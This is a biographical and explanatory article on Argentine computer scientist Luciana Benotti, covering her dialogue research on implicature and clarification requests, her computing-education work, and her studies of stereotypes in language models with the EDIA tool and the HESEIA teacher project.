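# Luciana Benotti: from dialogue research to fairness in language technology in Argentina

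## Education, posts and fields of work

Luciana Benotti is an Argentine computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that builds programs to analyse or produce human language. She is an associate professor at the Universidad Nacional de Córdoba and leads research on artificial intelligence (AI) at Fundación Vía Libre, an Argentine digital rights organisation. She first studied dialogue, including how people and machines understand what a speaker leaves unsaid and how they recover when understanding fails. She later turned to fairness, especially the stereotypes that programs learn from their training text. She told El Cronista, an Argentine business newspaper, that the people who reflect on the social effects of AI come from other disciplines, and that nobody can tell where a technology may fail without knowing exactly how it works.

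### The vocabulary of the two fields

A conversational implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it, which the listener works out from context. Benotti's doctoral thesis, *Implicature as an interactive process* (2010), opens with an example. A mother tells her daughter to buy some food for Tiffy. The daughter takes money from a kitchen drawer, walks to the cheapest grocery and comes back with low-fat, salmon-flavoured cat food. The mother didn't mention the drawer, the shop or the kind of food, but she counted on her daughter to work them out, because both know where the money is and that Tiffy is a slightly fat cat that likes salmon.

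"Grounding" has two senses, which are easy to confuse. In collaborative grounding, speakers establish a shared understanding of what was meant and repair it when needed. If someone says "leave the parcel on the table", a friend asks "the one in the kitchen?" and the first person nods, they have grounded the instruction. Symbol grounding means linking words to things outside language, such as the word "table" to that particular table. A household robot would need to do both to put the parcel in the right place.

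The fairness work uses the term "word embedding" for a list of numbers that represents a word. Words used in similar contexts have similar lists, as "tea" and "coffee" do because both appear near "cup" and "drink". Benotti explained the idea to El Cronista with the puzzle "man is to surgeon as woman is to…". The usual way to solve it is to subtract the numbers for "man" from those for "surgeon", add those for "woman" and find the word whose numbers are closest to the result. If that word is "nurse", the arithmetic has reproduced a stereotype from the training text.

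A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to estimate which words or sentences are likely. A phone keyboard does this on a small scale when it suggests "you" after "thank". Fairness researchers call a program biased when its output systematically treats social groups differently, often following a stereotype. For example, a translation program is biased if it writes "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse when the original sentence doesn't specify the person's sex.

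### Studies in Patagonia, Bolzano and Nancy

Benotti had her first computer in 1985 and told El Cronista that computers had been with her all her life. She said she went into language processing because she sensed that a revolution with great social impact was coming. On a trip to Korea in 2002, she had found everybody absorbed in their mobile phones, which was a culture shock at the time, and imagined that the rest of the world would go the same way.

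By then she was studying computer science at the Universidad Nacional del Comahue, in Patagonia. *Benotti, Luciana*, her entry at CONICET, Argentina's national research council, dates this first degree from 2000 to 2005. Benotti writes in *Current Posdoc, PhD and MSc students* that she was also a teaching assistant there in 2003 and 2004, in artificial intelligence and the theoretical foundations of computer science. Her final thesis dealt with planning in a dialogue system. Planning here means automatically searching for a series of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. Her test bed was FrOz, a program in the style of 1980s adventure games.

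She stayed with the subject in her master's degree, which CONICET dates from 2004 to 2006, overlapping with the end of her first degree. Her thesis was on dynamic planning in a dialogue system. The publication list on her website places it at both the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid and the Free University of Bolzano, under the European Union's Erasmus Mundus scheme, while her short biographies mention only Bolzano. The programme is listed as Computational Logic by CONICET but as Computational Linguistics on her website.

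Benotti then did her doctorate in Nancy, in north-eastern France, between 2006 and 2010, supervised by Patrick Blackburn, a logician who remained her co-author for more than a decade. In 2009 she won the Best Student Paper Award at SIGDIAL, the main specialist conference on dialogue, for a paper on how instructions give rise to requests for clarification. Her thesis, which she defended on 28 January 2010, concerns implicatures that arise from the causal links between actions. For it, she analysed recorded human conversations and built a text-adventure game that could negotiate these implicatures with a player.

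Biographies of Benotti name different institutions for this doctorate, but they all refer to the same degree. Benotti's *About me* lists "INRIA Nancy Grand Est". Khipu's *Luciana Benotti*, a speaker profile for a Latin American meeting on AI, lists Université Henri Poincaré with "Loria/INRIA" in brackets, and a later Khipu profile lists Université de Lorraine and INRIA. The title page of the thesis shows each institution's role. Université Henri Poincaré awarded the degree, and LORIA was the laboratory. INRIA, the French national institute for research in computer science and applied mathematics, employed the supervisor, and Nancy – Grand Est was its regional centre.

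A French laboratory of this type has several parent institutions, whose employees work in the same teams. Loria describes itself as a research unit shared by the CNRS (France's general research council), the university, the engineering school CentraleSupélec and Inria. It officially dates from 1997 and has about 500 people in 28 teams, half of them joint teams with Inria. Université Henri Poincaré merged with three other institutions to form the Université de Lorraine in January 2012, two years after Benotti's defence, so some later biographies use the new name for her degree.

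### Return to Argentina and the posts in Córdoba

Benotti most likely moved back to Argentina in 2010, after her defence, though no public document gives the day or month. She assisted Blackburn's course on dialogue and discourse in Nancy from 2007 to 2010, and her courses at the Universidad Nacional de Córdoba begin in 2010. That year she also taught a one-week course in Buenos Aires and was a visitor at the University of Southern California. She joked to El Cronista that she would not have come back if she had wanted to become a millionaire.

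In Córdoba she joined FAMAF, the university's faculty of mathematics, astronomy, physics and computing. She lectured on introductory algorithms from 2010 to 2013. In 2010 and 2011 she also lectured on artificial intelligence with Laura Alonso Alemany, who later co-authored the work on stereotypes. Benotti was an associate professor by November 2021, when she stood for chair of NAACL, the North American chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The date of her appointment to that rank is not on record.

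Her second post in Córdoba is with CONICET. The council employs career researchers and places them at universities and institutes, where they pursue their own research and supervise council-funded doctoral students. Many also teach. CONICET lists Benotti as an adjunct researcher, which is the second of five grades in its research career, not a temporary teaching post as "adjunct" can mean in English. She works at the same faculty, and her registered topic is the automatic processing of language and vision, together with "ethical considerations". CONICET's *Internal doctoral fellowship*, the entry for one of its doctoral students there, lists her as director of a project on the social and cultural evaluation of large language models.

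The date Benotti joined CONICET is undocumented, but Khipu's earlier profile, from 2019 or later, already describes her as a researcher there. The council still listed her in April 2026. Her own biography did not mention CONICET in July 2025, but this is weak evidence that she had left, because her biography on the 2021 NAACL ballot also omitted it and Khipu's later profile included it.

While she chaired NAACL, Benotti told El Cronista that computing research in Argentina is badly underfunded. Doctoral fellows earn a small fraction of what a company or a foreign university would pay them, so it is very hard to keep a team together, and many Córdoba graduates go to MercadoLibre, the Argentine online marketplace. She said the national funding agency had supported no computing projects in the latest round of the country's main grant scheme. Her group also lacked the computing power to train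 the largest language models. She thought so few people in the country knew the field that those who evaluated its researchers did not understand them.

### Visiting posts and awards

While based in Córdoba, Benotti spent several periods abroad. Her NAACL ballot biography lists stays at the University of Southern California (2010), the Universidad de Costa Rica (2012), the University of Lorraine (2013), Roskilde University in Denmark (2014), Stanford (2018) and the University of Trento (2019). The Center for the Study of Language and Information hosted her at Stanford.

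The same biography mentions, without years, an IBM SUR award for work on robust conversational interfaces and a Google RISE award for outreach with AI-based technology for education. Robust conversational interfaces are dialogue programs that keep working when a user's input is untidy or unexpected. In 2012 and 2013, IBM also funded an internship in her group and collaborated on a student's thesis about recognising leaders by their writing style.

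### Teaching children and beginners to program

The Google award relates to a third area of her work, computing education, which biographies tend to leave out. From 2014 on, Benotti published regularly on how children and beginners learn computing, often with the education researcher María Cecilia Martínez and with Marcos Gómez, whose doctorate she supervised. This work grew out of dialogue research, and the first paper, written with Martínez and Fernando Schapachnik, was about using chatbots to interest high-school students in computer science.

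The papers then covered most of the school system. A 2015 paper compared preschool and primary-school children learning basic concepts by programming robots, and a 2016 paper presented lessons from training computing teachers. UNC++Duino, a kit that followed in 2017, has learners start by snapping together graphical blocks and move on to writing robot programs in Python and C++. Two 2018 papers dealt with tools that give students automatic feedback on their work. A 2019 paper compared the programming abilities of primary-school children who had and had not used block-based tools.

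Benotti's most tangible contribution to Argentine classrooms is a textbook she wrote with nine co-authors. Fundación Sadosky, an Argentine foundation that promotes computing, published *Ciencias de la Computación para el aula*, a manual for the upper years of primary school, in August 2018 through its schools programme, Program.ar. The series of manuals, which the foundation produced with several national universities, was not officially launched until May 2021, as Benotti noted in *Updates* at the time.

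The same news list records that "Predicting Students' Difficulties from a Piece of Code", which she wrote with Marco Moresi and Gómez, was accepted by the journal *IEEE Transactions on Learning Technologies* in July 2021. The paper addresses a practical problem for any teacher with a large class, which is how to use the programs students have written so far to identify who needs help. At the 2019 Khipu meeting, the same three people had proposed predicting students' success with NLP techniques, applying methods made for human language to beginners' work. In 2018, Benotti and three co-authors modelled how long students take to respond in one-to-one tutoring dialogues, which could help a tutor decide when to wait and when to step in.

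Her teaching material later also covered the shortcomings of AI. In 2020 she produced a colouring book in Spanish and English with another adult and two children, aged 11 and 12. It playfully explains how language and vision programs work and where they fall short, for instance when a dialogue system cannot tell whom a speaker is addressing.

### Fundación Vía Libre

Outside the university, the work on fairness is based at Vía Libre. The foundation has worked since 2000 on human rights in settings that involve digital technology, according to *Beatriz Busaniche*, Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's profile of Vía Libre's executive director. Its subjects include free software, copyright and access to culture, voting machines and other electoral technology, surveillance, data protection and AI. It combines technical expertise with public campaigning and work on regulation. As an employer of researchers,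 it differs from CONICET, which funds scientific careers, because it wants findings that it can use in public debate.

As with the council, no document gives a starting date for Benotti's role at the Vía Libre foundation. The earliest dated link in her own news list is a panel with the foundation in July 2021 on the role of ethics in AI development, where she appeared with Alonso Alemany and Laura Ación. She thanked Vía Libre for its support when she was elected chair of NAACL in January 2022, and later that year the foundation published a report, which she co-wrote, on a tool for examining bias without programming. These show collaboration, but not necessarily a post. By October 2024, a report by Vergara (2024) for the digital-rights group Derechos Digitales listed Vía Libre as her affiliation above a chapter on teaching about stereotypes in AI. In July 2025, her own biography listed the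 foundation before the university and described her as the leader of the foundation's AI research.

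## Research on dialogue: what is left unsaid and how misunderstandings are repaired

Benotti's doctoral thesis is about instructions that leave some steps unsaid. One of its recurring examples comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who introduced the idea of conversational implicature. A man standing by his car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage around the corner. The passer-by implies that the garage is open and has petrol to sell, but could add "I don't know whether it's open" without contradiction, and the driver could also ask. Benotti therefore treats implicatures as negotiable. Two people settle between them what a remark implies, sometimes over many turns, and they do much of this through clarification requests, in which a listener signals a problem of understanding and asks the speaker to resolve it.

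### Granularity

The thesis starts from the AI researcher Jerry Hobbs's observation that people look at the world at different "grain sizes". A road is a line to someone planning a trip, a surface to someone crossing it and a volume to someone digging it up. Benotti applied this to conversation. In her story about the cat food, the mother could just tell her daughter to buy some. If she had asked the father instead, she would have told him to take money from the kitchen drawer, go to the grocery near Luciana's school and buy the low-fat salmon kind. Otherwise he would have gone to the most expensive shop in town, bought turkey flavour, which the cat refuses to eat, and paid by credit card, which costs 10% more.

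Both instructions convey the same actions, but the father's has a finer granularity. The more two people know in common, the more detail the speaker can leave out, because the listener can fill it in. The thesis is about how listeners do this.

### Evidence from recorded conversations

Implicatures are hard to study in recordings because nobody utters them. Researchers had mostly asked people directly whether one sentence implies another, but asking can prompt the inference. Benotti discusses an experiment by Geurts and Pouscoulous on whether "some of the B's are in the box on the left" implies that not all of them are. Participants drew the inference 62% of the time when asked about it directly, and 34% of the time when they only had to judge whether the sentence fitted a picture. She concluded that people draw such inferences when the answer matters to what they are doing. She therefore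 looked for conversations in which it mattered, and used clarification requests as evidence of the inferences.

Benotti chose the SCARE corpus, 15 conversations between pairs of people working through tasks in a 3D computer game. One person had the map and the list of tasks. The other, the player, moved through the game without knowing either. Both saw the same view on their screens. They expected to lose money if they pressed a wrong button, so the player had good reason to ask questions.

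In one exchange, the guide says they have to put a breathing device in cabinet nine. The player laughs and points out that the cabinets have no numbers. The guide then says it's back where they started, and the player asks in turn whether to go back through a door, around the corner and up the steps. Each question states a step the guide had left out. The pair needed about 25 turns to carry out this instruction.

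Benotti annotated one randomly chosen conversation of 449 turns and found 29 clarification requests, or 6.5% of the turns. About 65% of them concerned how to carry out an instruction, and most of the others concerned which object the guide meant. She published the count in a 2009 paper that won the SIGDIAL student award. The count was evidence against the linguist Jonathan Ginzburg's claim, based on a corpus of general British conversation, that people rarely ask about what an utterance implies. It shows that such questions can make up most clarification requests when a task depends on the answer, though one conversation cannot show how common they are elsewhere.

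### From an instruction to its missing steps

To predict these questions, Benotti used automatic planning. She described each action $a$ by its preconditions, $\mathrm{pre}(a)$, and by the facts that it makes true or false, $\mathrm{eff}^+(a)$ and $\mathrm{eff}^-(a)$. If a state $s$ contains all the preconditions, performing the action gives a new state:

$$\gamma(s,a) = (s \setminus \mathrm{eff}^-(a)) \cup \mathrm{eff}^+(a)$$

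Now let $K$ be the facts that speaker and listener share, and let $a$ be the action that the instruction names. If some precondition of $a$ is missing from $K$, a planner searches for a sequence of other actions, $\pi = \langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$, such that

$$\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq \gamma(K,\pi)$$

where $\gamma(K,\pi)$ is the state after all the steps in $\pi$. Those steps are what the speaker has implied. The listener can then carry them out, unless one of three problems gives grounds for a question:

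- **The plan fails in practice.** A guide tells a player to put a picture on the opposite wall. The player infers that he should pick it up and walk over, but the game doesn't let him pick it up, and he asks whether he is supposed to. The right way is to press a button.
- **There is no plan.** The player has no means of finding cabinet nine, because the cabinets have no numbers. The question concerns the precondition that he cannot meet.
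- **There are several plans.** The player has a route in mind but can't be sure that the guide means the same one, so he checks it step by step.

Grice's garage example shows how specific the predictions are. To get petrol, the driver must be at a garage that is open and has petrol. The passer-by has told him about the garage, and he can walk there, but he can't open it or fill its tanks. The method therefore predicts that he may ask whether the garage is open or has petrol, and that he won't ask whether he is already there.

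### A locked door and a golden key

Benotti built the method into Frolog, a text-adventure game inspired by FrOz, the game she had used during her first degree. The player types commands, and the program controls the character who obeys them. The program keeps one database of the full state of the game world and another of only what the player and the character have both learned. In an example from the thesis, the character is sitting on a couch, a golden key is on a table, and the player types "unlock the door with the golden key".

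1. The program looks up the preconditions of unlocking. The door must be locked and within reach, the key must fit it, and the character must be holding the key.
2. It compares them with the shared database. The character isn't holding the key, and from the couch can't reach the door.
3. The planner finds $\pi = \langle \text{stand up}, \text{take the key from the table} \rangle$.
4. The program tries these steps, followed by the unlocking, in the full database. They all work, and the door opens.

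The difference between the two databases matters if a thief has taken the key without anyone noticing. If the program planned with the full database, the character might steal the key back from a thief he has never heard of. Because the program plans with the shared database, he goes to the table instead, and the problem appears only when the program tries to carry out the plan.

With the planner off, Frolog behaves like an uncooperative person. When told to put a green frog on the table, the character replies that he can't because the table is out of reach. With the planner on, he gets up from the couch and puts the frog on the table.

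### What the method needs and where it fails

From the late 1970s, other researchers had tried to infer a speaker's whole plan for a conversation from what the speaker said. This was very slow because there were so many possible plans. Benotti's planner has a much smaller task because it starts from a known goal, the preconditions of one instruction. In a 2011 paper, *Classical Planning and Causal Implicatures*, she and Blackburn called the resulting inferences causal implicatures.

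This approach takes a lot of manual work, because someone has to write down the preconditions and effects of every action, describe every object and define terms such as "within reach". Frolog also assumes that the player knows all these rules exactly, and it accepts only commands. Writing the rules by hand is manageable for a small game world, but open conversation has no such list of actions.

The planner also treats anything missing from the shared database as false. If nobody has yet established that the golden key fits the door, the planner finds no plan, since no action can make a key fit. Benotti worked around this by omitting from the planner's goal any conditions that no action can change, and checking them only when the character acts. She then added a second kind of planner that can include actions with unknown results, such as looking. The first planner still returns only one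 plan, so Frolog cannot detect when an instruction has several possible plans and ask which one the player meant.

In the part of the corpus she analysed, Benotti could account for about 85% of the requests about carrying out an instruction. The planning method covered 58%, and other methods dealt with likely next steps and with missing details, such as whether to take the stairs up or down. Most of the remaining requests arose because people forgot things. One player, told to jump, said he didn't know if he could, although his written instructions explained how. Benotti designed the method around these same conversations, so the figures don't show how well it would work on new ones.

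### A test for clarifications

Clarifications are hard to recognise, and therefore to count, because many aren't phrased as questions and many questions only move the conversation on. In *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications*, Benotti and Blackburn (2021) developed the method of the thesis into a general test for clarifications.

Benotti and Blackburn built on the psychologist Herbert Clark's account of what has to go right when one person tells another to do something. At successive levels, the listener must pay attention, hear the words, recognise what they refer to and take up the proposal. Benotti and Blackburn tied each level to a modality, a channel through which people deal with the world. Success at one level is evidence of success at all the levels below it, so if someone sits down when told to, he must have heard the request.

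| What must succeed | Modality | Example of a clarification | Share in British conversation | Share in SCARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking up the proposal | Movement | "Do I take the stairs up or down?" | 2% | 53% |
| Recognising what is meant | Vision | "The red or the blue jacket?" | 47% | 32% |
| Hearing the words | Hearing | "What did you say?" | 31% | 9% |
| Paying attention | Social perception | "Are you talking to me?" | 10% | 3% |

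An earlier test by Malte Gabsdil relied on the word "OK". If a teacher says that there are only two people in the class, "OK, two people?" is an odd reply, so "Two people?" is a clarification. But if a sergeant reports an accident, "OK. Who is hurt?" sounds fine, so that question is a new step in the conversation. The trouble is that "OK" can mean "I heard you" or "I've done it". In one recording, a man following directions says "Ok. So you want me to go above the carpenter?", which is plainly a clarification although it begins with "OK". The revised test removes the ambiguity:

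1. Take an utterance and any later turn. The turn needn't come immediately afterwards, because an instruction stays open to clarification until someone shows that it has succeeded.
2. Choose a modality, and put in front of the turn a phrase showing that the utterance succeeded there. For movement, this could be "OK, I did it".
3. If the result sounds wrong, the turn is a clarification in that modality.

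"OK, I did it. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" sounds wrong unless the speaker is asking about his next move. Short extracts are therefore not enough for annotators, who need to see what happens afterwards.

With this test, two annotators of SCARE reached an agreement of 0.84 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Earlier studies of other corpora had reported 0.70 and 0.75. The paper recommends the test for crowdsourcing, but its annotators were one of the two authors and a friend, so the figure doesn't measure how well strangers would do.

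The 53% in the table comes from a count over 11,350 turns. Elsewhere in the paper, Benotti and Blackburn give 65%, the figure the thesis reports for its single conversation. Either number is far above the 2% in British conversation. Two other corpora fall in between, with 12% for phone travel bookings and 22% for building a model plane face to face. Benotti and Blackburn suggest that people ask more about actions when they share a task and a view of it, when only one of them knows what to do, when mistakes are obvious immediately or can't be undone, and when they have talked for a long time. This is plausible, but the four corpora differ in several of these ways at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

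### Making mistakes and recovering from them

In *Grounding as a Collaborative Process*, Benotti and Blackburn (2021) applied the same view of conversation to the neural dialogue systems of the time, arguing that these systems lacked collaborative grounding. In their view, making mistakes and recovering from them together is a key part of how people give words meaning, and a system trained on large amounts of successful dialogue would be unlikely to learn to do this.

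Benotti and Blackburn distinguished this from symbol grounding, the linking of words to sensor data. They disagreed with the many researchers who treated accurate links as proof that a system means what it says, because human perception and memory are unreliable too, and people get by through negotiating with each other. Even one-year-olds negotiate. A baby who asks for a doll and receives a pile of toys may pick out the doll and say "doll!" again, because it wants to be understood as well as to have the toy.

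Their evidence consists of a few conversations. In AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on the language model GPT-2, the player found a purse with seven gold coins. When asked how many coins there were, the program answered 81. When they pointed out the contradiction, it went on to describe an inn. They tried several times, but it never addressed the problem. BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook, did a little better. When told that "Blender" didn't mean the 3D software, it replied "Oh, I see", as a person might when accepting a correction. But soon afterwards it said that it liked to use Blender for making 3D models, so it was still using the word in the sense that had been corrected.

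Both kinds of grounding are necessary in a dialogue that Benotti and Blackburn examined from GuessWhat?!, a picture-guessing game. One player asks yes-or-no questions to find an object in an image, and the other answers them. A model playing the answerer got nine out of ten questions right but failed on "Is it the second one?" The previous questions had narrowed the search to four women at the back, counted from right to left, so "second" meant the second of those women. At the start of the game, the same words would have referred to a man in a more noticeable position, and the model's answer, "no", would have been correct. One dialogue can't show how often this happens, but it shows why recognising the objects in a picture isn't enough.

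Benotti and Blackburn argued that ordinary graphical interfaces do better than dialogue systems, because a file stays where the user puts it and a "cancel" button lets the user object. They recommended that developers let people interact with a dialogue system before rating it, and count the mistakes it cannot recover from. They also wanted systems to show their limits so that users could adapt.

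### Later evidence from language models

Later models produce far more coherent conversations than GPT-2 and BlenderBot, but the problem of repair remains. *It Couldn't Help but Overhear* (2024) goes further than the 2021 argument in explaining why. It compares a model that learns from recorded dialogues to someone overhearing a conversation, who can guess what the speakers mean but can't interrupt to ask. The recordings show when other people asked for clarification, but the decision to ask depends on what the listener has failed to understand, and people differ in when they ask. On this argument, adding more transcripts won't solve the problem.

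Two studies from 2025 measured this behaviour on a larger scale. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues compared conversations between people with conversations between people and language models. The models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification, and early failures of understanding predicted later breakdowns. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi, Zhou and colleagues gave models the same tasks either in one complete instruction or in pieces over several turns. The models performed 39% worse on average when the instruction came in pieces. They tended to guess the missing information early, commit to an answer and fail to recover when the guess was wrong. Both results support the 2021 claim for the models tested, but they don't show how often the newer models of late 2026 behave this way.

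There is also evidence that training can reduce the problem. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a model in simulated conversations and rewarded replies for their effect on the rest of the exchange. The model thus learned partly as a participant, as the overhearer argument implies it should. In a study with 201 people, the model raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

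## Examining stereotypes in language models with experts, teachers and students

Benotti turned to bias in language technology in 2021 and 2022, while she was still publishing on dialogue. Her panel with Vía Libre on AI ethics took place in July 2021. In 2022, Alonso Alemany, Benotti and colleagues proposed a way for people who can't program to look for stereotypes in word embeddings and language models (*A methodology to characterize bias and harmful stereotypes in natural language processing*).

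### Who should choose the words

Researchers had proposed many ways to measure bias, but most required programming and machine learning skills. As a result, people who knew about discrimination mainly labeled other people's data. Benotti and her colleagues wanted these people to decide what to test. They argued that refining the mathematics matters less than choosing the test words and sentences, which requires knowing how discrimination works in a particular place.

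The team bases much of its case on other researchers' criticism of bias metrics, the formulas that reduce a model's bias to a score. Maria Antoniak and David Mimno found in 2021 that the scores are very sensitive to the word lists used to compute them. Other researchers found that a lower score doesn't reliably mean less bias in the finished application, and that it is often unclear what well-known sets of test sentences measure. These findings show that the choice of words matters, but not that discrimination experts choose them better than computer scientists. To show that, the team would have to give both groups the same bias to describe and check their lists against a system's actual errors.

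In *Bias assessment for experts in discrimination, not in computer science*, Alonso Alemany, Benotti and colleagues (2023) added that experts in Latin America usually have neither a technical team nor training available, so they need to be able to work alone. The team also saw a risk that its argument might discourage NLP researchers who have no access to such experts.

### Two tests in EDIA

The team built a tool called EDIA, from the Spanish for "Stereotypes and Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence". Users can see how often a word occurs in the training text, read sentences that contain it, and run two tests. The screens use everyday terms such as "similar" instead of "vector" or "cosine".

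The first test is for word embeddings. The user writes two opposed lists, such as words for "young" and words for "old", and enters the words to examine. EDIA then shows which list each word is closer to, and how strongly it leans that way. The underlying measure is cosine similarity. If $u$ and $v$ are the series of numbers that represent two words, then

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

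The closer the two words, the higher the result, up to a maximum of 1. If each word were represented by only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 0.96, and (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0.

Alonso Alemany and colleagues ran this test on 16 English words and their Spanish translations. One list was "woman, girl, she, mother, daughter, feminine" and the other was "man, boy, he, father, son, masculine". In English, 8 of the 16 words leaned feminine, but in Spanish only 5 did. "Nurse", "care" and "wash" leaned feminine in English but masculine in Spanish.

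Grammar partly explains the result for "nurse". The Spanish list used the masculine form, *enfermero*, which leans towards the masculine words because of its grammatical gender rather than stereotypes about nursing. The team offered no explanation for "care" and "wash". The English and Spanish embeddings also came from different texts, so some of the difference may come from the texts rather than the languages. Anyone who simply translated the English test could wrongly conclude that the Spanish text was less stereotyped.

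Other researchers had dealt with grammatical gender by adding another mathematical dimension. Alonso Alemany and colleagues preferred to change the word lists, which a non-programmer can do. They recommended using words without separate masculine and feminine forms, such as verbs and abstract nouns, and comparing both forms of words that have them. *Enfermera*, the female nurse, was much closer to the feminine list than *enfermero* was to the masculine one. *Mujer* (woman) and *hombre* (man) were about equally close to their own lists, so comparing the two words for nurse reveals a stereotype that the first comparison had hidden.

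Single words cause another problem, because they can have several meanings. *Rico* can mean "rich" or "tasty", and it is also part of the names Puerto Rico and Costa Rica. EDIA's second test therefore uses whole sentences. The user types a sentence with a gap, such as "The * are good at maths", and supplies words to fill it, such as "boys" and "girls". EDIA ranks the resulting sentences by how probable the model finds them. The score comes from CrowS-Pairs, a set of English sentence pairs about stereotypes that Nikita Nangia and colleagues published in 2020:

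$$\text{score}(S)=\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid U_{\setminus i}, M)$$

Here $M$ is the word that differs between the sentences, and $U$ is the set of words they share. The program hides each shared word $u_i$ in turn and uses the model to estimate how likely that word is, given all the others. Equal scores mean that the model has no preference between the groups in that sentence. Unequal scores are harder to interpret, because a model may also give a sentence a higher score for its grammar or because its words often occur together.

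The team invented a story to show how experts would use the tool. A public office has a program that sends citizens' requests to the right department, but it often sends grant applications from Latin American hairdressers and bakers to the immigration department. A data scientist traces the errors to the word embedding. A social worker finds that the embedding was trained on newspaper articles that mostly link Latin Americans with catastrophes and troubles. He replaces the data scientist's one-word lists with longer ones, and drops "shop" because it often stands for Photoshop. His lists match the errors better, and he can use them to check other embeddings before the office adopts one.

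### Workshops with experts

The first trials used an earlier program that the team had adapted to Spanish. Junior data scientists easily applied it to wealth, age and geographical origin, but Alonso Alemany and colleagues found their work rather uncritical. Social scientists and journalists wanted more context and asked to read the sentences behind the numbers. One participant said, "I feel like I am torturing the data". The team therefore added the sentence search to EDIA. The social scientists' workshop, unlike the data scientists', explicitly encouraged criticism, so the contrast may be weak evidence of a difference between the professions.

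The number of experts who later took part is unclear. In one passage of their 2023 paper, Alonso Alemany and colleagues describe four workshops "involving 70 and 30 experts", two before the graphical interface existed and two after. In another, they describe three workshops with 50 people each. Participants explored biases about age, body weight, disability, poverty and home province. In one workshop, they found that a Spanish language model associated words for female sexuality with disease and words for male sexuality with health.

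The team reported that participants were satisfied. This is evidence that non-programmers can use EDIA, but it doesn't show how reliable their findings are. Most of the experts worked on gender, and the team evaluated the tool only in Spanish. The word test handles only opposed pairs, although users can cross two of them, such as male–female and young–old. EDIA also has no function for reducing bias. The team's most serious warning is that a user might take a good result as proof that a model is unbiased, when the user may only have chosen the wrong words.

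### From experts to schools

Benotti had long worked on computing education, and she and her colleagues took the subject of AI bias into secondary schools. In *A workshop on artificial intelligence biases*, Gómez, Dabbah and Benotti (2025) taught students how designers' choices, such as which categories and training examples to use, can make an AI system biased. Afterwards the students were less likely to agree that AI is free of social bias, that its designers don't influence its behaviour, or that its solutions are better than people's.

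A much larger project, HESEIA, followed in 2024. It was a course for secondary-school teachers, and its name is a Spanish acronym for "tools to explore bias and stereotypes in artificial intelligence". Ivetta, Gomez and colleagues (2025) report in *HESEIA* that 370 teachers enrolled and 245 finished. That is 66%, compared with an average of 41% for such courses in the region. The teachers took 36 hours of in-person classes and then taught their own lesson on AI and stereotypes. The project covered 189 schools and reached 5,370 students, most of them teenagers. The Mozilla Foundation, the Feminist AI Research Network and the Data Empowerment Fund supported the work, and a Google Research award that Benotti directed funded part of it.

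The course used a paper exercise to introduce minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ only in a social group or attribute. One teacher's pair was "A teacher from Buenos Aires is rich" and "A teacher from Buenos Aires is poor". Each teacher wrote sentences, marked their own answers, folded the sheet to hide them and passed it on. When the sheets came back with at least four people's answers, the teachers could see that even those from the same region disagreed about what was a stereotype.

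The lessons covered most school subjects. In a physics class on renewable energy, students discussed whether people on low incomes can adopt solar power. A biology teacher had students compare their own beliefs about sexually transmitted diseases with ChatGPT's answers, and then use EDIA to see how changing a few words affected a model's preferences.

The 245 teachers who finished also rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once at registration and once when they handed in their final project:

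| Statement | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| AI's decisions don't depend on people | 2.79 | 2.31 |
| AI has no opinions and can't discriminate | 2.84 | 2.04 |
| AI can make any kind of decision | 2.68 | 1.96 |
| Future AI won't make mistakes | 2.38 | 2.13 |
| AI solves problems better than humans | 2.57 | 2.17 |

All five changes were statistically significant, but there was no comparison group, and by the end the teachers knew which answers the course favoured. They had volunteered, and nobody followed up after the course to see whether the changes lasted. The second statement also combines two claims, and a teacher could reasonably accept the first claim but reject the other.

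### What the HESEIA sentences measure

The dataset contains the sentences that teachers and students entered in EDIA. The conference paper reports 45,416 sentences, while a May 2025 abstract by Ivetta and colleagues reports 46,499. According to Fundación Vía Libre's *HESEIA Sentence Bias Dataset* (2026), the 45,416 sentences came from 14,405 phrases with a gap, or about three per phrase. Participants also labelled the kinds of bias involved. Gender was the most common, and for almost every kind, more than half of the sentences with that label had at least one other.

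Ivetta and colleagues used the sentences to test four language models. They first asked each model to rate, from 1 to 5, whether a sentence expressed a stereotype. If the model recognised one, they asked separately whether it agreed with the values in the sentence. They counted "yes" and "don't know" as failures to reject it. For comparison, they used English CrowS-Pairs, a Spanish version of it and other datasets. The table gives the percentage of failures:

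| Model | Not recognised: HESEIA | Spanish CrowS-Pairs | English CrowS-Pairs | Not rejected: HESEIA | Spanish CrowS-Pairs | English CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.75 | 32.87 | 25.35 | 44.24 | 18.61 | 15.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.56 | 21.96 | 18.60 | 57.07 | 37.84 | 33.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.64 | 45.09 | 43.78 | 22.85 | 16.08 | 10.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.28 | 15.64 | 19.14 | 96.70 | 92.77 | 75.47 |

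These results are historical, since developers have replaced all four models. The models failed most often on HESEIA in every comparison. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the gap was 27 percentage points with English CrowS-Pairs and 20 points within Spanish, which is the fairer comparison.

The team concluded that the models were better attuned to stereotypes from other regions. Some of the sentences are consistent with this, such as one student's claim that the Cuarteto Cordobés is for uneducated people. *Cuarteto* is a popular style of dance music from Córdoba, and a model trained mainly on text from elsewhere might miss the prejudice about its listeners. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026), an independent study from Chile, also found a regional gap in knowledge. Language models answered questions about the culture of Spain better than questions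 about Latin America.

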